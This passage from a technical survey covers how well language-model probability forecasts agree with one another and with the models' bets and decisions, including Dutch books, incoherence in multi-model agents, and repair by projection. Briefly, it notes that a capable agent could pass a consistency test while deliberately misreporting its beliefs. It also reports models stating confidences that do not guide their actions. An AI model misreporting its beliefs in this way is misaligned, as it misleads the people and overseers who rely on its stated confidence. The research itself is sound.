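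A model might reasonably revise its forecast after seeing the market price. A forecaster who starts at 0.6 and sees a price of 0.5 might move to 0.55, and should then bet less. But this doesn't explain betting on the other side, because a forecaster who moves part of the way towards the price still puts the probability above it.

Small changes in the forecast could explain some of the reversals. When the price is 0.50, the match rate counts a forecast of 0.51 the same as one of 0.90, but a model that forms a new estimate before betting could easily go from 0.51 to below the price. The first-token readout could cause other reversals. Suppose a model's estimate for an event is 0.15. When asked to answer T or F, it may put 0.98 on F, which would be read as a forecast of 0.02. If the market price is 0.10, the right bet is "no" according to the readout but "yes" according to the model's estimate.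 The verbalized probabilities do not have this problem, but the bets often conflicted with them too.

### What seven models can show about calibration

Pal and colleagues ranked the models by consistency, ECE and Brier score, and compared the rankings. A positive correlation means that better calibrated or more accurate models tended to be more consistent.

| Kind of consistency | Correlation with calibration | Correlation with accuracy |
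|---|---|---|
| Updating, first-token | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Betting, first-token, linear utility | −0.46 | 0.54 |
| Betting, first-token, logarithmic utility | −0.25 | 0.64 |
| Betting, verbalized, linear utility | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Betting, verbalized, logarithmic utility | 0.11 | 0.64 |

With seven models, a rank correlation of 0.96 means the two rankings differ only by one swap between neighbours. Unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 0.3% of the time, and one at least as strong as −0.46 about 30% of the time. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the −0.46 correlation runs from −0.90 to 0.45, which is too wide to show whether calibrated models bet more consistently or less. The models are also not independent, since two come from OpenAI and three from Google.

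The correlation for updating is unlikely to be due to chance, but it arises partly because both scores use the model's later estimate. The consistency score compares that estimate with the calculated update, and the calibration score compares it with the diagnoses, so a model whose later estimates are too extreme will do badly on both. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a calibration test on other questions would predict how coherently a model updates.

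The betting comparison avoids this overlap because it measured calibration on a separate set of 127 questions. But with so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster with evenly spread forecasts would have an average ECE of about 0.09, so chance could easily change the ranking of models with similar scores.

One well-calibrated model that bets against its own forecasts is enough to show that calibration doesn't guarantee consistent bets. Pal and colleagues report this inconsistency even in models that are well calibrated on the task.

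### Could a rational agent have made these choices?

The betting experiment specifies what the model should maximize, but in most real decisions we don't know how an agent weighs the outcomes. A model that gives a patient a 20% chance of disease but still diagnoses it may give a lot of weight to avoiding a missed case. To allow for this, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of whether a roughly rational decision-maker, with some set of preferences, could hold the stated beliefs and make the observed choices.

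Let p be the stated probability of disease and u(a, 1) and u(a, 0) the values of taking action a when the disease is present and absent. The expected value of the action is U_a(p) = p u(a, 1) + (1 − p) u(a, 0). The agent takes each action with a probability q_a, and chooses these probabilities to maximize

$$\sum_a q_a\,U_a(p) - C(q),$$

where C is a convex penalty that can make the agent spread its choices over several actions. With a small penalty, the agent nearly always takes the best action. With a larger one, it sometimes takes worse actions, as a person might through carelessness or habit.

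Such an agent must pass two tests. The first is that once we know its stated probability, knowing its choice must not help us predict the patient's condition, because the patient's details affect the choice only through that probability. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of disease, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the disease in 40 patients, 20 of whom have it. Of the other 60, 10 have it. The stated probability is perfectly calibrated, but the patients the model diagnosed are three times as likely to be ill as the rest, so the model must have used information that its stated probability left out.

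The second test requires that, as the stated probability rises, the agent's choices shift towards actions that are relatively more valuable when the disease is present. We don't need to know the values in advance, because a linear program searches for any set of values under which the choices shift this way. The agent fails if none exists.

Yamin and colleagues proved that, apart from a technical relaxation of the penalty, choices pass both tests exactly when some such agent could have made them with the stated beliefs. They applied the tests to GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models assessed patients for structural heart disease, for diabetes, and for conditions in children with fever or crying. The models stated a probability in one session and, in a separate one, chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

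The models failed the first test in all 16 combinations of model and task, but most of the failures were small. On average, knowing the model's choice as well as its stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting the patient's condition by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and by 5% to 6% for the others. In several combinations, knowing the choice did not improve the predictions. Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not remove the dependence. The models did better on the second test, where the only clear failure was Llama 4 Scout's on the fever task.

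A model can fail the first test without concealing anything. If it rounds 0.27 and 0.33 to 0.3 when stating a probability but not when choosing, its choices will contain information that its stated probabilities lack. The test also assumes that the value of an action depends only on whether the disease is present, so a doctor who worries more about missing a disease in young patients could fail despite reporting honest beliefs. Conversely, a sufficiently capable agent could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

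The same study used a version of the expected evidence rule from the forecasting checks to test whether the models' stated probabilities were coherent with one another. The models usually violated this rule by much more than a statistical model trained on the true frequencies did. Models that did well on the tests of choices did not necessarily do well on this one, so acting in line with stated probabilities is a different property from stating coherent probabilities.

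### Incoherent beliefs, or a number that guides nothing

Suppose a model states a probability of 0.6 for an event and then, at a market price of 0.5, bets that it won't happen. The bet makes sense only if the event's probability is at most 0.5. The model may have given the same event two probabilities in response to two prompts, the kind of incoherence that rewording a question can also reveal. If it would trade on both probabilities, a bettor could sell it a "yes" ticket for 60 cents and a "no" ticket for 50 cents, and keep 10 cents after paying $1 on the winning ticket.

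But perhaps the 0.6 plays no part in the model's decisions. Then a bettor could not collect the 10 cents, because the model would never pay 60 cents for a "yes" ticket. The stated number would instead mislead people who rely on it to predict what the model will do.

We could distinguish these explanations by asking the model to bet on an event and on its complement in separate sessions. The Kelly formula converts each bet into an implied probability. For example, a stake of 20% on "yes" at a price of 0.5 implies a belief of 0.6. If the two implied probabilities sum to one, the bets may reflect a coherent view that differs from the model's stated probability. If the sum is not one, the bets are incoherent.

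Pal and colleagues did not run this test, but they found that each model chose sides similarly under the two utility functions, with a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.90. This suggests that something stable guided the bets, though it need not have been a probability, since a model that always backed the favourite would be just as consistent.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence that models can state probabilities without acting on them. Models could answer a question or abstain. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong one lost λ points, and abstaining scored zero. If a model's confidence is c, its expected score from answering is c − λ(1 − c), so it should answer only if c is at least λ/(1 + λ). That threshold is 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100.

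The models answered almost every question whatever the penalty, and telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. The table gives results from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are scaled to the size of the penalty.

| Model | ECE | Decisions that fit its stated confidence | Score, own decisions | Score, rule applied to its confidence |
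|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.50 | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.58 | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.48 | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 0.47 | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

A simple program that applied the rule to the stated confidence would have avoided most of the losses. But even with the rule, all four models scored below zero, the score a model would get by never answering. Their confidence was much too high, so they are not examples of calibrated models that act badly.

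Sobotka and colleagues found a similar gap in their games. In about 95% of games, the model would have earned more by playing the best response to the belief that the probe decoded. The probe may just have been good at extracting useful information, since a formula trained directly on the game history predicted the opponent's strategy almost as well. But the models also did worse than they would have by acting on the beliefs they stated, a comparison that doesn't depend on the probe. Putting the decoded beliefs into the prompt changed the models' choices considerably but did not reliably improve their payoffs.

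A language model's confidence does guide some of its decisions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B's measured confidence predicted which questions it would decline to answer. When given no threshold, it tended to decline if its confidence was below about 39%.

How confidence is measured can also affect whether it seems to guide a model's behaviour. In another experiment, Pal and colleagues challenged models' answers, for example by telling them that they were wrong, and checked whether the models defended their more confident answers more often. They scored this on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the rate of sticking to an answer always rises with confidence. With first-token probability as the measure of confidence, GPT-4o scored 0.84, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44 and Llama 3.1 8B only 0.04. Llama's score was 0.59 when confidence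 was measured by sampled frequency instead.

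## Several models combined into one agent

In some agents, a planner sends each part of a forecasting question to a different model or tool, called a component, and assembles the answers. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, tested whether the assembled probabilities are coherent.

One question was which sector would produce the largest stock market listing by a US AI startup in 2026: infrastructure, model labs, applications or other. Kotawala asked a different model about each sector, using a yes-or-no question that did not mention the other three. The four probabilities were 0.39, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.71. Exactly one sector must win, so they should sum to 1, but they sum to 2.50. If the agent treated them as fair prices for tickets that each pay $1 if the named sector wins, a bettor could sell it all four for $2.50 and pay out $1.

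None of the four models is incoherent, because each gave a single probability, and any number from 0 to 1 is coherent on its own. The models in such an agent can also be calibrated. If two different models answered the two forms of the question in the two-clue example, each would be perfectly calibrated, but their answers would conflict on 32% of the paintings.

Kotawala describes the four sector probabilities as well calibrated too, but the wider results suggest otherwise. The sector question was the worst of 100 similar lists of alternatives. The probabilities summed to more than 1 on 88 of them, and the average sum was about 1.37. If exactly one outcome on each list happens, calibrated probabilities would sum to 1 on average. The models' probabilities were about 11 percentage points too high per outcome, so the models were miscalibrated as well as incoherent. In the abstract of a workshop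 version, *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* claims only that components can be calibrated "in principle".

The probabilities summed to nearly one on familiar questions. For the 2028 US presidential election, three models gave the possible outcomes probabilities of 0.46, 0.53 and 0.02, which sum to 1.01. The sums were much higher on unfamiliar questions, such as which company would lead a particular AI benchmark at the end of 2026.

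### When coherent components are enough

Combining coherent components is guaranteed to produce a coherent agent only if no logical constraint links the questions that different components answer. Suppose one component estimates the probability of rain in Lima and another estimates the probability that a party wins an election in Norway. Every combination of outcomes is possible, so any two probabilities are compatible, and multiplying the probabilities of the separate outcomes gives a joint distribution. But suppose the components instead estimate the probabilities of a Democratic win and a Republican win in the same election. Each component could be certain of its own candidate and still be coherent by itself, but the pair would be incoherent because both candidates can't win.

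To state this formally, suppose that each question belongs to one component and that the agent uses that component's answer unchanged. Let L₁, …, L_k be the coherent sets of answers for the k components, and let G be the coherent sets of answers to all the questions together. Kotawala's theorem is that local coherence guarantees global coherence exactly when

$$G = L_1 \times L_2 \times \dots \times L_k,$$

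where the right-hand side contains every combination of locally coherent answers. G can never contain more than these combinations, because a jointly coherent set is coherent in each of its parts. If it contains fewer, some combination is locally coherent but globally incoherent, and the components produce it when each states its own part.

Checking components in pairs can miss incoherence among three or more. Suppose three components each consider a different pair from the same three coins, and each gives a probability of 0.9 that its two coins show different faces. Any two of these probabilities are compatible. But at least two of the three coins must match, so at most two of the three statements can be true, and their probabilities can't sum to more than 2. Here they sum to 2.7. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges this limitation of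 its coherence tests, which cover propositions two at a time.

An agent can avoid the problem by having every component answer every question coherently and then averaging the answers, because an average of coherent sets of probabilities is coherent. With four components, this takes four times as many answers.

### Measuring the distance from coherence

Kotawala measures incoherence by the residual, ε*, which is the straight-line distance from the assembled answers x to their projection x*, the nearest coherent set:

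$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - x_i^*)^2}$$

Suppose one component gives a Republican win probability 0.6, another gives a Democratic win probability 0.6, and nobody else can win. The probabilities must sum to one, so the projection subtracts 0.1 from each, leaving 0.5 and 0.5. The residual is √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.141. For any two answers a and b that must sum to one, the residual is |a + b − 1|/√2.

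For a list of n alternatives, the residual is the discrepancy in the sum divided by √n, as long as the projection doesn't push any probability below zero. For the four sectors, this gives 1.50/2 = 0.75.

### The test on 1,876 groups

In the main test, Kotawala asked each of four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 70B) for a written probability eight times per question and averaged the answers. The test used negation, "and" and "or" questions from Paleka and colleagues' forecasting set, and lists of alternatives from Polymarket.

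Kotawala then projected each model's answers to a group of related questions so that every model was coherent on the whole group. A random draw decided which model's answer the agent would use for each question. Any incoherence in the agent's answers therefore had to come from mixing the models. Four random draws for each of the 469 distinct groups gave the total of 1,876.

| Relation | Incoherent groups | Average residual (groups with known outcomes) |
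|---|---|---|
| List of alternatives | 94% | 0.098 |
| Negation | 66% | 0.114 |
| Or | 43% | 0.072 |
| And | 33% | 0.054 |

As before, the rules for "and" and "or" only set limits on the probabilities, which are easier to satisfy than the exact sum that negation requires. The 66% for negation understates how often different models conflict, because in a quarter of the draws both questions went to the same model, whose answers already summed to one. When the questions went to different models, about 88% of the pairs were incoherent.

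These percentages include tiny discrepancies. In about half of the groups with known outcomes, the residual was at most 0.004.

The size of the residual depends on how much the models disagree. For negation, the average squared residual should equal the average of the variances of the models' answers to the two questions. If the answers to each question have a standard deviation of 0.15, the typical residual is also 0.15. Kotawala's formulas predicted the average squared residual to within 7% for every relation except "and", where the prediction was about 20% too high. For negation, the formula follows from the random assignment, so the match is not independent evidence about the models.

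The disagreement was stable in a smaller test with three of the models, where asking each question 32 times instead of 8 barely changed the residuals. Mixing four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 produced smaller average residuals, between 0.019 and 0.058 depending on the relation.

Real agents do not usually choose components at random, so Kotawala also let Claude Haiku 4.5 act as planner on 20 lists. It chose a model for each outcome and wrote the background information for it. The average residual on these lists fell from 0.231 with random assignment to 0.113 with the planner, but all 20 were still incoherent.

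### What the incoherence cost

To estimate the cost, Kotawala simulated 1,770 bets on groups of events with known outcomes. In each one, a bettor divided its capital among the events in proportion to the agent's probabilities. With $100 and the four sector probabilities, it would stake $15.60, $29.20, $26.80 and $28.40. The score was the logarithm of the share staked on the event that happened. The market odds don't affect a comparison of two allocations, because they multiply both payoffs equally.

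Projecting the probabilities before betting improved the average score by 0.115 nats, the unit of the natural logarithm (95% confidence interval 0.056 to 0.187). This means about 12% more capital after a typical bet. The average counts bets without exactly one winning event as zero. Over the 1,252 bets with exactly one winning event, the gain was 0.168 nats.

On the same 1,252 bets, the gain was only 0.006 under two other rules, a capped Kelly rule and a rule based on maximum entropy. The confidence interval, −0.003 to 0.017, included zero. Both rules make the probabilities coherent before choosing the stakes, so the projection has little left to correct.

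Even the 0.115 doesn't measure only the loss from incoherence, because on negation pairs and lists of alternatives the simulation compares two ways of making the probabilities coherent. One divides them by their total, and the other, the projection, subtracts the excess equally. For the four sectors, the projection subtracts 0.375 from each probability, which leaves 0.015, 0.355, 0.295 and 0.335. The projected allocation scores 2.3 nats worse than the proportional one if the first sector wins, and 0.1 to 0.2 nats better if another sector wins.

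The lists of alternatives also supplied nearly half of the total gain, although they made up only 162 of the bets with one winner. Their gain averaged 0.60 nats per bet, with a wide confidence interval of 0.15 to 1.15. Across all relations, the average gain was 0.221 nats for the quarter of bets with the largest residuals and zero for the half with the smallest.

### Stronger models

Kotawala repeated the test on the Polymarket lists with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 with its reasoning switched off, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick.

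| | Original four models | Stronger four models |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent groups | 94% | 97.8% |
| Average residual | 0.118 | 0.072 |
| Gain from projection, nats per bet | 0.60 | 0.107 |
| 95% confidence interval for the gain | 0.15 to 1.15 | −0.12 to 0.36 |

The stronger models were incoherent about as often, but their average residual was 39% smaller. Half of their residuals were below 0.042, and about a quarter were above 0.10. The projection improved their Brier score by 0.012 (confidence interval 0.009 to 0.015). The betting gain could easily be zero, so the rerun does not show that incoherence between stronger models costs a bettor money, even under the proportional rule.

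### Repairing the answers

A running agent can apply the projection before it uses the probabilities:

1. List the questions, the component that answers each one, and the logical constraints between them.
2. Project each component's answers onto the nearest set that is coherent for its own questions.
3. Assemble the answers.
4. Project the assembled answers onto the nearest set that satisfies all the constraints.

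For a list of alternatives, the last step is usually to subtract an equal share of the excess from each probability. If that would make a probability negative, the program sets it to zero and divides the remaining excess among the others. For "and" and "or", several limits can apply at once, so the program corrects the answers for one limit at a time and cycles through the limits until the answers settle at the nearest coherent set. None of this requires another call to a model, and repairing a list takes about a millisecond.

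The first step is harder. If the planner defines each subquestion in a fixed form, a program can read the constraints from those forms, but if it divides up the work in ordinary prose, someone has to work out how the questions are related.

In one of the worst "or" groups, the agent gave A 0.00, B 0.02 and "A or B" 0.92. The last probability cannot exceed the sum of the first two, so the projection changes the three to 0.30, 0.32 and 0.62. The answers for A and "A or B" came from Claude, whose own answers were coherent, so Claude must have given B about 0.92, while the other model gave it 0.02. The projection adjusts the numbers without checking which model's answer for B was better supported.

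By the projection theorem, the repair always lowers the total squared error if the real outcomes obey the constraints. For the four sectors, it lowers the total by 0.56 whichever sector wins. The repair lowers all four probabilities, which makes the winning sector's less accurate, but the improvement in the other three outweighs this.

The repair can increase the total error if a constraint is false. Suppose an agent gives three candidates 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and correctly leaves 0.2 for someone not on the list. If the program treats the list as complete, it raises each probability by 0.067. If the unlisted candidate then wins, the total squared error rises from 0.22 to 0.34.

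Something like this seems to have happened in the "or" groups, where the repair worsened the Brier score by 0.003. The repair improved the score by 0.014 for negation, 0.008 for "and" and 0.005 for lists. Kotawala attributes the worse score for "or" to recorded outcomes that violate the "or" rule, for example when A happened but "A or B" is recorded as false. The theorem supports this explanation, because the repair cannot increase the total error on a group whose outcomes satisfy the rule.

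Kotawala also tested the projection on each model separately, after using Platt scaling to correct its calibration.

| | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0.0357 | 0.0173 | 0.2280 |
| After Platt scaling | 0.0004 | 0.0250 | 0.1850 |
| After Platt scaling and projection | 0.0005 | 0.0279 | 0.1822 |

After Platt scaling, the pooled answers were almost perfectly calibrated but still incoherent enough for the projection to improve the Brier score. As in the two-clue example, the gain came from better resolution, while calibration became very slightly worse. Platt scaling may have caused some of the incoherence, as it did in Yuan and colleagues' test.

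### Why search and prompting did not reliably help

Kotawala also tried three repairs that rely on the models. In the first, each model searched the web for its own outcome before answering. On 30 lists, the average residual rose from 0.260 to 0.283, and 20 of the lists did not become more coherent. The largest increase was on a question about the world's population in mid-2027, with three possible ranges. Every model found recent UN estimates, but the models did not divide the probability among the ranges. Each gave its own range a probability of about 0.7, so the sum rose from 1.25 to 2.22.

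The second repair was to give each model the other outcomes on the list. On 100 lists, this lowered the average residual from 0.235 to 0.090. Adding that the probabilities must sum to one lowered it only to 0.081, a difference that could be due to chance. A model that sets one probability without access to the others cannot enforce the sum. With both additions, 18 lists became less coherent, mostly political and economic questions on which the separate answers had already summed to nearly one.

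In a further test on 20 lists, the models also received one another's earlier answers. The average residual fell from 0.519 to 0.298, but every list was still incoherent and three got worse, possibly because the models revised their answers at the same time. If the total is too high and four models each lower their answers by the whole excess, the new total will be too low. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the starting residual was more than twice that of random assignment on the same lists, for reasons Kotawala could not fully explain.

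The third repair, having another model reconcile the answers, worked better. It lowered the average residual from 0.214 to 0.028 on 100 lists, but 15 lists still had residuals above 0.05, and seven became less coherent. The reconciling model has to infer the constraint and then do the arithmetic, and it can make answers that were already nearly coherent less coherent.

A model can also make mistakes when it reconciles forecasts of a single event. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a supervising model that had to choose the best of ten forecasts, and 7.2% of the time it picked one of the worst.

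Kotawala acknowledges that the comparison favours the projection because the program received the exact constraint, while the models had to infer it from text. A planner that could question the components repeatedly and write the final probabilities itself did much better. With GPT-5.5 in this role, all 200 lists were coherent, although it made almost seven times as many calls to the components. This fits the earlier finding that models are much more coherent when they are given related questions together.

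The outcomes of those lists were still unknown, so the test could not show whether the planner's forecasts were also more accurate. On Paleka and colleagues' questions, Kotawala found that asking a single model the related questions together improved the Brier score by 30%, while projecting its separate answers improved it by only 5.5%. Joint revision made GPT-5.1 less accurate, so the benefit may depend on the model and how the prompt presents the questions.

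## What incoherence costs an agent that bets or decides

The losses described so far are all hypothetical. Kotawala simulated the bets, Pal and colleagues gave their models an imaginary $100, and Andrews and Sarkar point out that nobody can trade on the forecasts they collected, so the profits they calculated only measure incoherence. Whether a working agent would lose anything depends on how it trades and what it uses its probabilities for.

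### What a bettor needs

To collect a guaranteed gain, a bettor needs an agent that does three things:

- It quotes prices on logically related questions, such as an event and its complement.
- It accepts bets on either side at those prices.
- It does not check its positions together before accepting another bet.

Few language models are used this way. A program that trades in prediction markets might be, particularly if it acts as a market maker, offering to buy and sell at prices it sets.

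An agent that buys tickets but never sells them can lose to a Dutch book on an event and its complement only when its prices for the two sum to more than one. Never selling can greatly reduce the agent's loss. In Li and colleagues' test, the sum of Qwen3.8-27B's first-token probabilities for a label and its negation differed from one by 0.293 on average, and it was nearly always too low. A bettor who could both buy and sell at those prices would have gained about 29 cents per pair of $1 tickets, while one who could only sell to the model would have gained 1.5 cents. Jev's sums were mostly too high, so the same restriction would have lowered the gain only from 6.4 cents to 5.9.

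An agent can also prevent the loss by checking its positions together. Before buying tickets on both an event and its complement, it only has to add up the two prices. This gets harder with more questions, because thirty yes-or-no statements can allow over a billion possible worlds. Dragonevskiy notes that checking a whole set of probabilities for coherence is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, but that checking every group up to a fixed small size is manageable. An agent can therefore catch simple Dutch books and miss complicated ones, although a bettor would also find those hard to construct.

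The bettor needs neither special knowledge of the events nor any intention to exploit the agent. The philosopher Alan Hájek points out in his handbook chapter *Dutch Book Arguments* that a foolish or kindly bookmaker could sell someone a losing set of bets by accident.

### How a margin removes the gain

Suppose an agent gives a statement the probability s and its negation the probability n. It protects itself with a margin d, buying $1 tickets at d below its probability and selling them at d above. If s + n is more than one, the bettor sells the agent both tickets, receives (s − d) + (n − d), and pays out 1. If s + n is less than one, the bettor buys both tickets for (s + d) + (n + d) and collects 1. In both cases,

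$$\text{guaranteed gain} = \lvert s+n-1\rvert - 2d.$$

If the result is zero or negative, there is no guaranteed gain. A margin of 0.032 therefore cancels an error of 0.064, which was Jev's average. For example, an agent with probabilities of 0.700 and 0.364 would buy the tickets for 66.8 and 33.2 cents, for a total of $1.

A margin that covers the average error doesn't cover larger ones. Jev missed by more than 0.1 on 19% of pairs, and a margin of 0.05 would leave those pairs open to a Dutch book. In the two-clue example, the conflicting answers of 0.8 and 0.8 would need a margin of 0.3. The agent would then buy at 50 cents and sell at $1.10, so nobody would buy from it.

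Dragonevskiy restates a general theorem, published by Peter Walley in 1991, that buying and selling prices avoid a sure loss exactly when some coherent set of probabilities fits between them. If the agent uses the same margin d for every question, it avoids a sure loss exactly when some coherent set lies within d of all its stated probabilities. The arbitrage profit that Andrews and Sarkar calculated equals the largest change to any single probability needed to reach the closest coherent set, so it is also the smallest sufficient margin. On an average stock-day, GPT-OSS-120B would need a margin of about 0.2 percentage points and Mistral Small 3.2 about 20. The agent that gave four sectors a total probability of 2.50 would need 37.5 points.

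Wide margins make the agent miss trades that it would have expected to profit from. The agent can prevent Dutch books without any margin by projecting its probabilities onto a coherent set before quoting prices. But even with coherent prices, it can still lose money to a bettor who knows more. When both clues point to a forgery, the two-clue model gives coherent probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A bettor who combines the clues knows that 94% of these paintings are forgeries and expects to gain 14 cents on each 80-cent ticket.

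### Is an exploitable agent irrational?

The Dutch book theorem is mathematics, but philosophers use it to argue that incoherent beliefs are irrational. Hájek sets out the argument in four steps:

1. Your degrees of belief match the prices at which you would bet.
2. If those prices break the rules of probability, there is a Dutch book against them.
3. If there is a Dutch book against your prices, you are open to a loss whatever happens.
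4. If you are open to such a loss, you are irrational.

The second step is the theorem, and philosophers dispute the other three.

De Finetti equated degrees of belief with betting odds, but the two can differ. Someone who needs a dollar for the bus home may accept a bad bet for a chance of getting it. Susan Vineberg's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also considers a person who knows that a statement is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood but has no idea which. Being 50% confident seems reasonable, but if the person will buy or sell a $1 bet on the statement for 50 cents, they are certain to lose money to anyone who takes the right side.

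One reply is to replace money with utility, a measure of how much the person values each outcome. Hájek objects that utility is usually defined using a theorem that already derives probabilities from rational preferences, so the Dutch book would no longer be needed. The link between belief and betting can fail more simply in language models, which often bet against their stated probabilities.

The argument also assumes that bets that are fair individually are also fair when taken together. Vineberg describes someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus and might accept either of two $2 bets but sensibly refuse to take both. This objection matters little for an agent that makes small bets from a large balance and cares only about profit. The philosopher David Christensen restricted one version of the argument to "simple agents" who value only money and value every dollar equally. A trading program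 could be such an agent, though few people are.

Another objection is that the mere possibility of a loss proves little. An incoherent person may never meet a clever bettor, and can decline the bets if they do. Hájek compares the possibility to that of a painful death in Venice, which people can rule out by never going there, but which is hardly a reason to stay away. Some defenders reply by considering situations in which people must post odds and let an opponent choose the bets. Even then, the opponent could choose the opposite side of every bet, creating what Hájek calls a "Czech book", which guarantees the incoherent person a gain.

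Hájek answers the Czech book by saying that people should accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. Suppose a coherent person gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its complement 0.4. If someone offers a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens for 50 cents, and one that pays $1 if it doesn't for 30 cents, this person will buy both and be certain to gain 20 cents. Coherent people can therefore take guaranteed gains too, but only incoherent people will accept a guaranteed loss on bets they consider fair.

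Many philosophers regard the loss as a symptom of an underlying fault, which is valuing the same thing in two different ways. The fault remains even if the person never bets. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) describes the general strategy of Dutch book arguments as judging states of mind by the choices they lead to. In the 1926 paper that introduced the argument, Ramsey wrote that an incoherent person's "choice would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered", and called this absurd. A language model that gives an event different probabilities when the question is worded differently is an unusually literal example of the fault.

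However, some incoherent beliefs do not seem to involve two valuations of one thing. Vineberg's example is a person who is less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem because they don't know it has been proved. Hájek asks whether failing to see that two sentences are equivalent is inconsistency or just a gap in logical knowledge.

Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, objects that the argument connects beliefs to preferences, which are not clearly part of what makes a belief reasonable. Someone who is more confident of P than of "P or Q" seems to have made a mistake about P and Q, whatever they want. Christensen (1996) had tried to avoid this problem with a version in which beliefs only "sanction" certain bets as fair. Vineberg replies that beliefs can't sanction bets without preferences. She concludes that the argument reveals a defect in how a person evaluates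 options if their beliefs guide those evaluations in the standard way.

An agent that sets its prices from its stated probabilities meets that condition by design, so most of the dispute does not affect it. A chatbot whose probabilities guide none of its actions does not meet the condition, but Joyce's argument from accuracy, described earlier, still applies to it because the argument assumes nothing about bets.

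### One agent or many sessions

A bettor can also exploit an agent that updates its beliefs incorrectly. The standard method, which Vineberg's article credits to the philosopher David Lewis, uses bets placed at different times. Suppose an agent gives E a probability of 0.5, and gives A a probability of 0.6 if E happens. But if it learned that E had happened, it would give A only 0.4. The bettor trades with it as follows:

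1. The bettor sells the agent a $1 ticket on A for 60 cents, with a refund if E does not happen.
2. The bettor also sells it a ticket that pays 20 cents if E happens, for 10 cents.
3. If E happens, the bettor buys a $1 ticket on A from the agent for 40 cents.

The agent loses 10 cents whether or not E happens. If E happens, it loses 20 cents on A and gains 10 cents on E. If E does not happen, it gets the refund but loses the 10 cents it paid for the ticket on E. To plan this, the bettor has to know how the agent would react to E. If the agent is a publicly available language model, the bettor can find out in advance by giving it the evidence in another session.

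Hájek reports an objection from Christensen that conflicting valuations at different times need not be irrational, just as a husband and wife can disagree without either being irrational. A bettor could still make a Dutch book against the couple. The same question arises when separate sessions of a language model give conflicting probabilities. Andrews suggests giving the model one role for each batch of questions and testing coherence within that role, because it isn't clear that a model playing different roles should give the same probabilities. But a company that pays for the bets made in all the sessions would lose money to a Dutch book whether or not the sessions count as one agent, just as the couple would lose money from a joint account.

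Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that incoherence across separate prompts is unavoidable for any system that works by predicting the next word. In one example, a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked whether A is true, 0.4 for B, and 0.8 for "A or B". These probabilities are coherent if A and B can't both be true. But if the model always writes the more likely word, it will deny A, deny B, and affirm "A or B". Goldstein builds on such cases to argue that the probabilities a model writes must be incoherent too, although a model might avoid this incoherence within a single conversation.

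*Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) illustrates a related difference between predicting sentences and judging whether they are true, using a language whose only sentences are "p", "not p", "q" and "p or not p". If a model gives "p" and "q" a probability of 1/4 each and "not p" a probability of 0, only 1/2 remains for "p or not p", even though that sentence is certainly true.

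These arguments do not show how large the incoherence must be, and GPT-OSS-120B's was very small even across separate sessions.

Goldstein also argues that next-word predictors will have cyclical preferences, which allow a "money pump". Suppose, for example, that a model learns from three equally common kinds of writer. One ranks three goods A, B, C from best to worst, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A model that always gives the most common answer will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. If it owns B, a trader can charge it a cent each time to swap B for A, A for C, and C for B, after which it has B again and is three cents poorer.

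Critics of money-pump arguments say that a rational agent would foresee the cycle of trades or stick to a plan. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson replies that some money pumps work even against agents who look ahead. Foresight also does little to help a model that receives each offer in a new session with no record of the earlier trades.

In *Dutch Books and Money Pumps*, Andrews, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) observed incoherent probabilities and cyclical preferences in language models, and noted that a bettor or trader could exploit them directly. Andrews and Sarkar cite the paper for its proposals to repair these weaknesses.

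Other evidence on preferences is mixed. Andrews describes a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods. On a scale where 1 means all the choices fit one set of preferences, its average score was above 0.997, higher than people had scored in comparable experiments. This was a fairly easy test, with only two goods and a limited number of budgets. In a 2026 study, Tak and colleagues found widespread violations of the standard axioms of rational choice, but fewer when models reasoned for longer.

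### Decisions with no opponent

Most agents that use probabilities face no one who is trying to exploit them. For these agents, calibration is a real protection. Suppose an agent chooses its action from a single probability, p, that X is true. The action pays u₁ if X is true and u₀ if it is false, so the agent expects

$$p\,u_1 + (1-p)\,u_0.$$

If the probabilities are calibrated, X is true for a share p of the items with forecast p. The agent takes the same action on all of these items, so its average payoff equals the payoff it expected.

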